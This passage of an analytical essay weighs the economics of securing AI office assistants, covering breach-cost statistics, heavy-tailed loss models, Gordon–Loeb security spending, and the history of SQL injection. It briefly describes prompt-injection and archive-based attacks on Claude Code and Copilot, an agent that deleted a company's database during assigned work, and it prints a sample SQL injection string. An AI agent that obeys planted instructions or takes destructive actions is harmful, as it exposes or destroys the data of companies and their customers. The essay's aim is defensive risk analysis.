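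If "may" is read as "will", there is no sign that the forecast has come true. IBM's data don't support its premise either, because human error caused 23% of the breaches in the study and malicious attacks caused 55% (Underhill, 2026, *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*). The 21% of breaches that were AI-related can't be compared with the 23% caused by human error, because the first figure describes what a breach involved and the second describes its cause, so a single breach can count towards both. IBM's data also end in February, too early to settle a forecast for the year.

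None of the three forecasters gave a probability. Their records are almost impossible to judge without one, because a forecaster who was 95% sure and wrong should lose much more credit than one who was 55% sure. A forecast that could be scored might be a 20% chance that, before the end of 2027, a company will tell a regulator that an agent it deployed exposed the personal data of at least 100,000 people. Because the company will probably blame a bug in other software, the forecaster would also need to specify how to score the forecast in that case.

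### Why attackers may not bother

Sceptics have a good explanation for why the disaster hasn't happened, which is that criminals have easier ways to steal a company's data. A criminal can send a fake login page to 500 employees and wait for one to type in a password. Underhill reports that phishing was the most common way into the organisations in IBM's study for the fourth year running. Other common routes included abusing valid accounts and impersonating staff to the help desk. All of these work whether or not the company uses AI, and the attacker doesn't have to guess which model processes the email or which tools it has.

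The failure of 6,000 emails and 720 test attacks suggests that prompt injection has also become harder. If models keep improving faster than attackers do, prompt injection, the most feared trigger of a breach, could become rare before it causes any publicly confirmed loss.

Both points are strong, but attackers can compromise an agent without prompt injection. In August, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that worked 80% of the time. As Willison describes it, the agent unpacked an archive and ran ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the same archive. The model never obeyed a planted instruction, so training it to ignore such instructions might not have helped. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command. This was a demonstration by an expert, and no company is known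 to have lost data to it.

AI assistants can also make simple attacks more damaging. A thief who phishes an employee's password may get access to her assistant along with her account. He can then ask the assistant where the customer data is instead of searching through years of folders. An investigator would record the breach as phishing, even if the assistant had made the theft much larger.

The sceptics also leave out breaches that involve no attacker. Human error and IT failures together caused 45% of the breaches in IBM's study, and PocketOS lost its database through a mistake by an agent carrying out its assigned work. Models may make fewer such mistakes as they improve, but criminals' preference for phishing does not make these mistakes less likely.

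### What IBM's averages mean

The average breach in IBM's study cost $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before. IBM has published several other averages for breaches involving AI, and they are easy to mix up.

| Breaches | Average cost |
|---|---|
| All 602 | $4.99 million |
| With an AI-related incident | $5.33 million |
| Without an AI-related incident | $4.70 million |
| By attackers who used AI | $6.04 million |
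| By attackers who did not use AI | $5.03 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Model inversion | $6.07 million |

Rows two to five come from Joos (2026), *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*. The $6.04 million figure is about attackers who use AI, mostly to impersonate people or write malicious software, so it isn't evidence about how much access a company should give its own assistant.

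The $6 million figure has caused particular confusion. IBM's press release gives it for breaches by attackers who used AI, while the web page for the same study, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), gives it for model inversion. Both are correct after rounding. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) then wrongly gave $6 million as the average for all breaches and $4.99 million as the previous year's average.

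Other figures also differ between sources. Claims Journal puts the average cost of a healthcare breach at about $6.4 million, while most accounts put it at $6.64 million. Baker Donelson reports that the US average of $11.5 million was 11% higher than the year before, while another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), reports a 14% increase. These differences are too small to affect any decision about an agent's access.

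Breaches with an AI-related incident cost an average of $5.33 million, against $4.70 million for those without, but this gap doesn't isolate the cost of attacks on AI agents. If the two groups make up the whole sample, the overall average of $4.99 million implies that about 46% of breaches had an AI-related incident. That is more than twice the 21% in which attackers targeted AI models or applications. The 46% probably includes breaches involving "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval, which Baker Donelson says featured in 43% of incidents. Much of the extra $630,000 may therefore come from staff pasting documents into chatbots. Companies that use a lot of AI may also have costlier breaches because they are larger or richer.

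### Why other studies find much smaller losses

Ponemon's interviewers ask staff at each organisation what the breach led to and put a price on each activity. According to Paubox's *Healthcare tops breach costs for 13th consecutive year*, the activities cover detection and escalation, notifying the people affected, the later response, and lost business. This method captures costs that never appear on an invoice, such as the time of staff pulled from other work. SecureWorld reports that detection, escalation and lost business make up about $3.18 million of the average breach cost. Lost business is the easiest part to get wrong, because it depends on an estimate of how many customers would have stayed without the breach.

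The $4.99 million average also depends heavily on which breaches Ponemon leaves out. The 2026 edition covers only medium-sized breaches, of between 2,590 and 115,380 records. Ponemon excludes breaches of millions of records because they would distort the average, according to Paubox. It has also excluded very cheap breaches, according to *Methodology Behind Annual Data Breach Cost Report*, a summary of a talk about an earlier edition.

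Studies that include small incidents find much lower typical costs. *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (Sasha Romanosky, 2016) analysed about 12,000 incidents, with cost figures for fewer than a thousand. The typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its yearly revenue. For data breaches alone, the median cost was about $170,000, but the average was almost $6 million. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that studies recorded cyber losses, put the typical loss at about $200,000 in 2020, with one in ten above $20 million. Both studies are old, and costs have risen since.

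Typical losses in insurers' data are also far below IBM's average. Insurers record claims for incidents as small as the theft of email from one mailbox, and they count only the losses a policy covers, which may exclude business lost when customers leave. Claims data therefore tend to understate the full cost to the company, while interviews that ask managers to estimate lost business could overstate it.

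These studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. Romanosky's median is the cost of a typical breach, and his average is 35 times as high because it includes a few enormous losses. A company can use the median to estimate what its next breach will probably cost, but to estimate its costs over many years it needs an average that includes those enormous losses.

### The heavy tail

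Losses have a *heavy tail* when a few very large ones make up much of the total. A common model for such losses is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. In this distribution, the average divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), where σ measures how widely the losses spread. If the median breach costs $0.5 million and the average costs $5 million, the ratio is 10, so σ = √(2 ln 10) ≈ 2.15.

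Any percentile of the loss is then the median multiplied by e^(zσ), where z is the same percentile of the standard normal distribution. For the 95th percentile, z is 1.645, so the loss is $0.5 million × e^(1.645 × 2.15), or about $17 million.

| Percentile | Loss |
|---|---|
| 50th (median) | $0.5 million |
| 90th | $7.8 million |
| 95th | $17 million |
| 99th | $74 million |

In this example, 86% of breaches cost less than the average. About 8% cost more than $10 million, the threshold for a major breach. These major breaches account for 77% of total losses, and the most expensive 1% of all breaches account for 43%.

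Experience is a poor guide to losses like these. A company that asks ten others what their breaches cost has a 43% chance of hearing of no loss above $10 million, and may conclude that a breach costs only a few hundred thousand dollars. A study that excludes the largest breaches also understates the average loss. Dropping every loss above $10 million from this example would lower the average from $5 million to about $1.2 million, even though more than nine-tenths of the breaches would remain.

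IBM's limits have a similar effect. The largest breach in the 2026 study involved 115,380 records, so the study includes hardly any breaches above the threshold of 100,000 people. Scaling up the average cost doesn't give a reliable estimate for larger breaches. At the average of $4.99 million, a breach of 2,590 records would cost $1,927 a record, and one of 115,380 would cost $43 a record. Applied to the 3.7 million records that Sears Home Services exposed, those rates give estimates from about $160 million to $7 billion.

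A heavy tail strengthens the case for restricting access. Suppose a company can't prevent any breaches but limits each agent's access so tightly that no breach can cost more than $10 million. The average loss in the example then falls from $5 million to about $1.9 million. Halving the number of breaches without reducing their size would save less. In practice, no access rule can guarantee a dollar limit on losses.

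The numbers in the example are invented, and the result depends on the shape of the loss distribution's tail. With the same median but a smaller spread, major breaches would be rarer and a limit would save less. Cyentia's 2020 figures suggest a heavier tail than the example's, with a lower median and more losses above $20 million. None of these studies measured breaches by agents, and those losses could follow a different pattern. When an agent deletes a database, the damage is limited to what its company has to lose, but a leak can also harm everyone whose details are leaked.

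Losses at different companies may also happen at the same time. The Drift thieves used one vendor's tokens against hundreds of customers within ten days. In July, Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's Copilot for Word that can spread in a similar way. Hidden instructions in one document can lead Copilot to copy them into the next document it helps to write, which can then infect others. After 144 days, Microsoft had no fix that covered the whole class of attack. No one has reported criminals using this method. If they did, an insurer covering a thousand companies exposed to it could not treat them as separate risks.

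### Costs that fall on customers

A company's loss is only part of what a breach costs. Suppose the office assistant leaks the details of 150,000 customers, and each spends an hour changing passwords and checking bank statements. At $20 an hour, their time is worth $3 million, and the company bears none of that cost unless a court or regulator makes it pay. Some customers will lose much more to fraud, and for others the main harm may not be financial.

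PocketOS's customers and the owners of the stolen Instagram accounts bore costs of this kind too. Companies can also pass their own costs on to customers by raising prices after a breach, and IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) has a section on this.

However, some of the business a company loses goes to its competitors, and IBM's average still counts it as a loss. Society may therefore lose less than the company does from lost business, but more from fraud and wasted time. In a large leak of personal data, the harm to customers could easily exceed the harm to the company. A manager who compares the price of an access review with only the company's own expected loss leaves out the harm to customers, and so may reasonably skip a review that would be well worth its cost when everyone's losses are counted.

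## What it costs to put security off

The company could launch the office assistant now and review its access later, or finish the review first. Launching now brings the benefits sooner, while reviewing first means the assistant never runs with access it doesn't need. The company can compare the two options in money, but only by guessing how often breaches happen.

### The price of a year's delay

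A company's expected loss for a year is its breach rate multiplied by the average cost of a breach. Controls on the assistant's access lower the breach rate, but they cost money to set up and run. The price of going a year without them is therefore:

expected loss without controls − expected loss with controls − cost of the controls

Suppose a breach costs $5 million on average, which is close to IBM's figure, and controls costing $30,000 a year would cut the annual chance of a breach from 4% to 2%. The controls would reduce the expected annual loss from $200,000 to $100,000, so after subtracting their price, each year of delay costs the company an average of $70,000. If the same controls cost $120,000 a year, the company would save an average of $20,000 a year by doing without them.

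Only breaches that the controls could affect belong in this calculation. If a thief got in with a phished password and never used the assistant, limiting the assistant's access would have made no difference. A company that uses its overall breach rate will overstate what it loses by waiting.

Launching sooner also has value. Suppose the review takes two months, and having the assistant for those two months would be worth $160,000, or $800 for each of the company's 200 employees, after subtracting the expected loss from a breach in that time. Delaying the launch then costs $160,000 once and avoids a loss of $70,000 in every later year, so the review pays for itself in about 2.3 years.

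### How much to spend on controls

The $30,000 was an arbitrary choice. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information such as a customer list. In their model, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that an attack happens. If the company spends an extra *z*, the probability of success falls to S(*z*, *v*), and the company's net gain, which is also the price of delay, is [*v* − S(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*.

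The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and that no amount of money makes the information perfectly safe. One function with these properties is:

S(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β

Here α and β measure how well the spending works. With β = 1, spending 1/α halves the breach probability, and spending twice that cuts it to a third.

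The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For this function, that happens at:

*z** = ((αβ*vL*)^(1/(β+1)) − 1) / α

If *v* is no higher than 1/(αβ*L*), even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the best amount to spend is nothing.

Gordon and Loeb also study a second function, *v*^(α*z*+1). With α = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, the company should spend nothing if *v* is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because protecting it would cost too much. Their example of the second case is a company's plan to sell a division. So many people know about the plan that monitoring them all isn't worth the expense. An assistant with all three parts of the lethal trifecta might be a similar case, but the company could remove one of those parts, an option Gordon and Loeb's model leaves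 out.

### A worked example

In the first function, setting β = 1 and α = 0.0001 per dollar means that spending $10,000 a year on controls halves the breach rate. The model covers a single period, which can be a year, so *z* is yearly spending. Because the function is proportional to *v*, the chance of an attack can be included in either *v* or *L* without changing the result. It is simplest to include it in *v*, which makes *v* the yearly breach rate and *L* the full $5 million.

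At a breach rate of 4%, the expected loss without controls is $200,000 a year. The first $10,000 of spending reduces that loss by $100,000, the second by about $33,000 and the third by about $17,000. The best total to spend is (√20 − 1) / 0.0001, or about $34,700, which lowers the breach rate to about 0.9% and the expected loss to about $44,700. A year's delay therefore costs $200,000 − $44,700 − $34,700, or about $120,600. When β = 1, the formula for this cost simplifies to (√(*vL*) − √(1/α))².

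| Breach rate without controls | Best yearly spending | Breach rate with controls | Cost of a year's delay | Time for a $160,000 review to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0 | 0.2% | $0 | Never |
| 1% | $12,400 | 0.45% | $15,300 | 10.5 years |
| 4% | $34,700 | 0.9% | $120,600 | 1.3 years |
| 10% | $60,700 | 1.4% | $368,600 | 5 months |

When the breach rate rises fourfold, from 1% to 4%, the cost of delay rises almost eightfold. Holding the launch for a review is a good investment by most companies' standards at 4% but a poor one at 1%, because the company will probably have replaced the assistant long before 10.5 years have passed.

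Nobody knows which of these rates is more accurate. The scarcity of public cases suggested a ceiling of 0.03% to 0.3% a year for major breaches, depending on how many stay secret. If about 8% of breaches are major, as in the lognormal example, the ceiling for breaches of all sizes is 0.37% to 3.7% a year. Delaying security by a year would then cost at most $1,300 at the lower ceiling and $109,000 at the higher one. The public record is therefore not enough to decide whether the company should postpone its launch.

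The value of α is also a guess. In the example, controls cut a 4% breach rate by a factor of 4.5. This happens to match the gap in incident rates in Teleport's survey, but the survey can't show how much of that gap the controls caused. If halving the breach rate took $100,000 a year instead of $10,000, a year's delay would cost about $17,200 at a breach rate of 4% and nothing at 1%.

### Launching first and reviewing later

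Besides reviewing before launch or not reviewing at all, the company could launch now, collect the $160,000 and finish the review two months later. If the review happens on time, this is the better plan even at a breach rate of 4%, because the $160,000 already accounts for the risk of a breach in those two months.

But companies tend not to finish such reviews, as Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says of access left over from pilots. Suppose the company will use the assistant for another three years. At 4%, never doing the review would cost it 3 × $120,600, or about $362,000. Launching first is the worse choice if the chance that it never does the review is above 44% ($160,000 ÷ $362,000). At 1%, three years without controls would cost only $46,000, so launching first is the better choice even if the company is certain never to do the review.

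A manager could change these odds with little effort by having the assistant's wide permissions expire after two months unless someone renewed them. If everyone forgot the review, the assistant would stop working, and people would notice quickly.

### The 37% limit and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss on extra security. This limit holds for both of their functions, but for the first the highest share worth spending is (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which is 25% when β = 1, 30% when β = 2, and approaches 37% as β grows. In the worked example, the best amount to spend is 17% of the expected loss when the breach rate is 4%, and 25% when it is 1%.

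The result appeals to finance departments because it caps the security budget. It also shows managers that the expected loss isn't the right amount to spend. But it depends on the shape of the function. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the result to many other functions, while Willemson and Hausken found functions for which it fails. With those functions, the best amount to spend can be half the expected loss or even nearly all of it.

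The limit can fail when a company has to buy security in one piece. Suppose the only way to restrict the assistant is to rebuild how it logs in to every system, which would cost $150,000 a year and remove an expected loss of $200,000. The company gains $50,000 by paying, even though it spends 75% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that extra security has no fixed costs. This is reasonable for a company that only needs its staff to spend more time on reviews, but less reasonable for one that must first create separate accounts for its agents.

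Fixed costs can also make security not worth buying. At a breach rate of 1%, the company gains $15,300 a year from the best controls, so it is better off without them if their fixed costs exceed that amount, which could be a small part of one engineer's salary.

The limit also depends on attackers not reacting to what the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides how much to invest in breaking in. In that model, a company may do best to spend up to the whole potential loss, and the Gordon–Loeb amount is too low across a broad range of starting levels of vulnerability. This matters for thefts by people who choose their targets, but not for an agent that deletes a database by mistake, since nobody is trying to cause the deletion.

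### Access that grows and models that improve

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat, the vulnerability and the loss as constants. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes this assumption for attacks that come in bursts, as the thefts through Drift did. But the risk from an agent also changes because the company keeps connecting it to more systems.

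The office assistant might start with mail and files, then get access to the calendar, the customer database and the payment system. Each connection adds something an attacker could steal or damage. It can also make older connections more dangerous, since some tools are safe only on their own. Most pairs of connections are harmless, but someone has to check them all, and the number of pairs grows from 6 with four connections to 28 with eight.

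If the breach rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each year as the company adds connections, delay costs $15,300 in the first year, $46,800 in the second, $82,500 in the third and $120,600 in the fourth. A review that costs $160,000 in lost benefits then pays for itself in about 3.1 years instead of 10.5, as long as the controls also cover the new connections.

The risk could also fall without any action by the company. The newest models let through far fewer hidden instructions than models from a few months earlier, by OpenAI's measure. If the breach rate starts at 4% and halves every year, the review pays for itself in 1.8 years, only half a year later than if the rate stayed at 4%. If the rate starts at 3% and halves every year, the review never pays for itself, because the assistant soon becomes safe enough without it.

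Better models probably make each connection safer, but they probably also lead companies to connect them to more systems and check them less. Which effect is larger depends on the company. One that plans to connect its models to payment and identity systems soon shouldn't count on the risk falling.

### Losses that could ruin the company

The calculation treats a 4% chance of losing $5 million as no worse than a certain loss of $200,000. That may be reasonable for a large bank, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million has reason to consider the largest losses it could face as well as the average.

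If the breach rate is 4% and, as before, 8% of breaches cost more than $10 million, the small company has about a 0.3% chance of bankruptcy each year from the assistant alone. Controls that cut the breach rate to 0.9% would reduce this to about 0.07%. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for this reason, and note that a risk-averse company should spend more than the formula gives.

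Bankruptcy also limits the owners' losses to what the company is worth. If a company worth $10 million has a breach that costs $40 million, the owners lose $10 million and the rest falls on creditors and customers. As in the earlier example, a $10 million cap lowers the average loss per breach to about $1.9 million. At a breach rate of 4%, a year's delay then costs the owners only about $31,000, and the review takes more than five years to pay for itself.

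The possibility of ruin therefore gives employees, and founders with all their money in the company, a strong reason to insist on controls. Investors who own small shares in many companies have less reason to insist on them, because they can afford to let one fail and don't pay for damage that exceeds its value.

### Harm to others

Customers can lose money even when the company survives a breach. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) interviewed executives who decide on security spending and found that companies gave little or no thought to harm to others when making these decisions. They reported this to the US Department of Homeland Security in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*.

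Suppose an average breach costs the company $5 million and outsiders another $3 million. At a breach rate of 4%, a year's delay costs them a combined total of about $216,900, and the review pays for itself in about nine months. At 1%, the delay costs $33,400 and the review takes 4.8 years to pay for itself.

The effect on the best level of spending is smaller. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that, in an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model, counting harm to others raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss. At a breach rate of 4%, that limit is about $44,000 a year. The actual increase in the example is about $11,800, because the company already spends enough to remove most of the risk.

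Customers might also gain from an earlier launch, for example if the assistant answers their questions faster. A complete calculation would include their gain, which could be the larger amount for a hospital or an emergency service.

### Whether late fixes cost more

Security engineers often argue that problems cost far more to fix later. If that is true of agents' access, the estimate so far of what delay costs is too low. Suppose a review costs $40,000 in staff time before launch but $120,000 a year later, because the company then has to work out which permissions people have come to depend on. The first year's delay adds $80,000 to the cost, provided that the company eventually does the review.

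The claim that late fixes cost more comes from general software engineering. Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics* included a curve, based on large projects of the 1970s, in which the cost of fixing an error rises about a hundredfold from a project's first stage to delivery. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation of the effect to this book or related work. One widely read table lists nine sources, but only Boehm's used data from real projects, and several of the others used invented examples. Yet when a small survey asked programmers about 11 supposed laws of software engineering, they agreed most strongly that errors in a project's requirements cost the most to fix once the software is in use.

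Menzies and colleagues tested the claim that delay makes defects harder to fix, using data from 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged about 47,000 defects, recording the phases in which each was introduced and removed and how long the fix took. If the claim is true, errors in the requirements should take much longer to fix during testing than during the requirements review.

The fixes took somewhat longer, but nowhere near a hundred times as long. The median fix took 13 minutes at the requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing, one of the last stages before delivery. For the hardest tenth of these errors, the time rose from at least 42 minutes to at least 126. Nearly all such differences were too small or too uncertain to count as real by the study's tests. The exception was planning errors, which took three times as long to fix once developers were testing individual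 units of code. The times varied so widely that the tests could have missed some moderate increases, but not one close to Boehm's curve.

For the office assistant, the main limitation is that the data cover only work before delivery, while a company that reviews an assistant's access a year after launch is changing a system people already use. Menzies and colleagues mention workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM who put the cost of fixing a defect in a large project after delivery at 137 and 117 times the early cost, but nobody can check those figures. All 171 projects also used the same disciplined process, with coaches and regular reviews, and projects with less discipline might accumulate more expensive problems. Two of the study's four researchers worked for the institute that developed the process.

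An agent's permissions also differ from a defect in a program, because an administrator can remove a permission in a minute, whether the assistant has been running for a day or a year. Most of the effort goes into finding out who will complain. That effort probably grows as more staff build their work around the assistant, though logs of what it has used could make a later review easier than one before launch. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so a company has no good reason to assume that a late review will take a hundred times as much effort, or even three times.

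### Waiting to learn the size of the risk

Delaying security lets a company launch earlier. It can also help the company avoid spending money on security it doesn't need. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn made this "wait and see" argument in 2003, with an example that Gordon and colleagues retell in their 2015 report.

A company is considering whether to hire security consultants for a year. They charge a nonrefundable $1 million, even if they start a month late. Their work will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which. If it hires them immediately, it can expect to save 12 × $120,000 − $1 million, or $440,000. If it waits, it will hire them only if the losses are high, and then save 11 × $200,000 − $1 million, or $1.2 million. Since there is a 50% chance of this, the expected saving from waiting is $600,000.

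Waiting is therefore $160,000 better, even though the consultants are worth hiring on average. (The assistant's early launch is worth the same amount by coincidence.) Waiting saves the company from wasting $520,000 if the losses turn out low, but costs it $200,000 in the first month if they turn out high. *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (Tatsumi and Goto, 2010) later combined this kind of analysis with the Gordon–Loeb model.

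The argument works only if the company is unsure how large its losses will be, can't recover what it spends, and will learn something useful by waiting. The first condition clearly holds for agents, but the second holds only in part. The company can't recover the staff time spent on a review or the benefits lost by launching late, but it can restore a permission within minutes if removing it was a mistake.

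The third condition is the weakest. In the example, the company learns everything from one month of losses, but serious breaches are so rare that a company relying on its own record will learn almost nothing until it has one. Suppose a manager thinks annual breach rates of 1% and 4% are equally likely. After a year without a breach, the probability that the rate is 4% falls only from 50% to 49%. After ten such years, it is still 42%.

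A company could learn its breach risk much faster by sharing information with other companies. Among 1,000 similar companies, a rate of 4% would produce about 40 breaches in a year and a rate of 1% about 10, so a shared count would quickly show which rate was right. Gordon and colleagues extend their example to include shared information. If a company can use other companies' reports to predict with 85% accuracy whether its losses will be high, its best plan is to hire the consultants immediately when the prediction is high losses and to wait otherwise. That plan is worth $646,000, which is $46,000 more than always waiting. The predictions have to be right more than 72% of the time for the plan to beat always waiting.

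Companies that use agents seldom share reports of breaches, and some can't tell whether they have had one. But a company can test its own assistant. In a week, it could plant harmless instructions in a few hundred emails to see whether the assistant follows them, or check how many sensitive files the assistant can open. This would reveal far more than a year of waiting and cost much less than a breach.

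The argument for waiting to add security also applies to the launch. A company that postpones a launch loses some benefits but can still launch next month, whereas it cannot recall a leaked customer list. When the risk is highly uncertain and the damage would be permanent, the option to launch later may be worth more than the option to add security later.

### Fixing the weak point that attackers choose

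The security researchers Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore make a different argument for waiting, using a model called the iterated weakest link. A company has many weak points and doesn't know which is the easiest to attack, but attackers do. In each round, the company decides which weak points to protect, and the attacker uses the easiest one that remains. If the company protects everything at the start, it wastes money on weak points that nobody would have attacked. It may do better to protect a few, see where the attack comes, and then protect that point.

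British card fraud followed this pattern. After banks used chips to secure card use in shops and at cash machines, criminals used cloned cards at foreign machines that lacked chip protection, and fraud also moved to online purchases. Many banks then gave customers card readers to protect online payments.

Suppose an agent has five risky connections, and each costs $20,000 to secure. Securing all of them costs $100,000. If the company instead secures each connection only after an attack, and each attack causes a $30,000 loss, it pays $50,000 for every connection attacked. Waiting is cheaper if attackers use only one of the five, and costs the same if they use two.

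Suppose that one attack in twenty costs $5 million instead of $30,000. The average loss per attack rises to $278,500, and waiting for even one attack costs about three times as much as securing everything. So a company can reasonably wait when each attack is small, but even a small chance of a very large loss can make waiting far too expensive.

The company must also notice the attack and identify which connection the attacker used. Deletions are easy to notice, but thefts often aren't. The three hosting companies in HD Moore's experiment couldn't fix a weak point they didn't know about. In its pure form, this strategy therefore suits agents' access to systems where damage is obvious and a separate backup can repair it, but it is poorly suited to access to confidential data.

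*The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before a product's release. In this version, that work reduces the company's uncertainty about its weak points and raises the attacker's costs. For the office assistant, even a short review could identify the two or three most dangerous connections, such as the sending tool and the shared files. The company could secure those first and leave the rest until it has reason to worry about them.

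### Selling first and fixing later

Vendors have their own reason to put security off. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company choosing when to release a product and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. A carmaker that finds a fault after selling 100,000 cars has to repair every one, while a software company writes one patch and sends it to everyone at almost no extra cost. If the patch costs $100,000 to write, that is $1,000 per customer with 100 customers and $1 with 100,000. The vendor therefore has an incentive to release early with more bugs and fix them once the market has grown.

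In the model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, because customers would benefit from having the flawed product sooner. In a 2003 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues add a competitor and find that the company whose product is more valuable to customers releases it earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, but also invests more in patches. On this view, an AI company that launches an imperfect agent and improves it every month may be serving its customers well.

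Companies that make agents can usually fix a flaw for all customers at once, as Anthropic could when it removed the permission that had let Claude follow links to an attacker's site. They also have more reason to care about flaws than companies whose customers install and run the software themselves. *Patching the Cloud* points out that a vendor that runs its own software bears a larger share of the cost of defects.

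Some flaws in agents, such as vulnerability to prompt injection, may never have a complete patch. A patch also can't undo a leak, and many of the people whose details leak never chose the product or gained anything from its early release.

The argument is weakest for the company that uses the agent. The agent's excess access comes from the company's own file permissions, accounts and tokens, which no vendor can correct for every customer at once. Google could change how Vertex AI deploys agents, but each customer still had to set up its own narrower account. This work is more like the carmaker's recall than the software company's patch, because the company has to repeat it for every agent and every connection. If the company waits until it has fifty agents, it will have roughly fifty times as many permissions to check as with one.

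## What earlier technologies went through

Companies put off securing other technologies long before language models existed. Their experience gives some idea of how long a known weakness can go without causing large losses and what eventually gets it fixed. For each technology, the important dates are when the weakness became public, when the technology became common, when the first very costly breach happened, and when a safe default or a binding rule arrived.

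### SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose an online shop looks up a customer's orders by pasting the name she types between two quotation marks in a command. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command and looks for orders where the customer is x or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns everyone's orders.

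Jeff Forristal described SQL injection in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998. A fellow researcher had already warned Microsoft, which, according to Forristal, replied that there was no problem (Motherboard, *The History of SQL Injection, the Hack That Will Never Go Away*, 2015). Forristal told Kerner in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered* that few websites used full SQL databases at the time. But in January 2002, Borland wrote in *Advanced SQL Command Injection* that data-driven websites had attracted almost every kind of organisation for several years.

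The remedy is a *prepared statement*. The website sends the database the command first, with a blank where the name goes, and sends the typed text separately. The database then treats that text as a name, whatever it contains. Java programmers could use prepared statements in 1997, before Forristal's article, and the popular database MySQL added them in 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), by the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

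Developers often didn't use the safe method. Mustafa Al-Bassam, a former hacker, told Motherboard that companies hired untrained programmers and that managers pressed them for working software rather than secure software. Troy Hunt, who runs a website that tracks breaches, put more of the blame on online tutorials that taught the unsafe method.

Criminals were also slow to exploit the flaw. In December 2009, IBM's Tom Cross told eWeek that criminals had worked out how to use it broadly only in the past year or year and a half (*An Unpleasant Anniversary*, 2009). Automation made this possible, because an attacker could have a program search Google for web addresses that looked vulnerable and test each one. The Pwnie Awards, which security researchers give for notable hacks and failures, noted an upsurge of automated attacks that had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites.

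The costliest theft of the period hit Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops and restaurants. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Albert Gonzalez* (2009), the intruders got into Heartland's corporate network through an SQL injection on about 26 December 2007. They then placed software on the payment system that copied card details passing through it, and took more than 130 million card numbers. By September 2010, the breach had cost Heartland $145 million, of which insurers repaid about $31 million.

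In April 2008, about four months after the break-in, an outside assessor confirmed that Heartland met the card industry's security standard. The standard didn't require a company to encrypt card data while it moved within the company. The theft was so large because the intruders could move from the corporate network to the payment system. Without that route, a flaw in a web page might have exposed only the database behind the page.

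The attacks declined when web developers moved to frameworks, ready-made toolkits such as Ruby on Rails and Django, which build database queries safely unless the developer deliberately bypasses the protection. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attacks peaked around 2010, and that a decade of compromises and leaks led to better defaults. He warns that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

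Other data support his date for the peak fairly well. SonicWall, a security company, saw the most attack attempts in 2010, while the number of reported flaws peaked in 2008. Vu and Nguyen (2024), in *Tracking Software Security Topics*, sorted 112,197 vulnerability reports from 1999 to 2016 by keyword and found a sharp fall in SQL injection after 2009. Both counts of flaws are crude. Vu and Nguyen's keywords for SQL injection included "attacker" and "remote", which appear in reports of many other flaws. A single database entry can also cover many flaws. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, gave an example that covered 54.

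SQL injection is still a problem, although David C also says it is "now rarely seen in websites". The non-profit MITRE ranked it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, up from third. The security company Backslash found that recorded SQL injection flaws rose 450% from 2020 to 2023. In 2023, a criminal gang used one in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from thousands of organisations, and may have made up to $100 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws*.

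New websites built on a good framework are probably safe from SQL injection, but the flaw persists in older products and in code written by careless developers. Its high rank on MITRE's 2025 list of reported flaws doesn't mean it causes many breaches. The data behind that list include only 4 SQL injection flaws that attackers are known to have used, compared with 20 for a related weakness in ninth place.

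### Windows worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Many worms exploit a *buffer overflow*, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites memory in a way that lets an attacker run commands. David C traces buffer overflows and SQL injection to the same mistake, in which the computer runs data as instructions. Buffer overflows became famous in 1988, when the Morris worm used one to spread through several thousand machines on the early internet.

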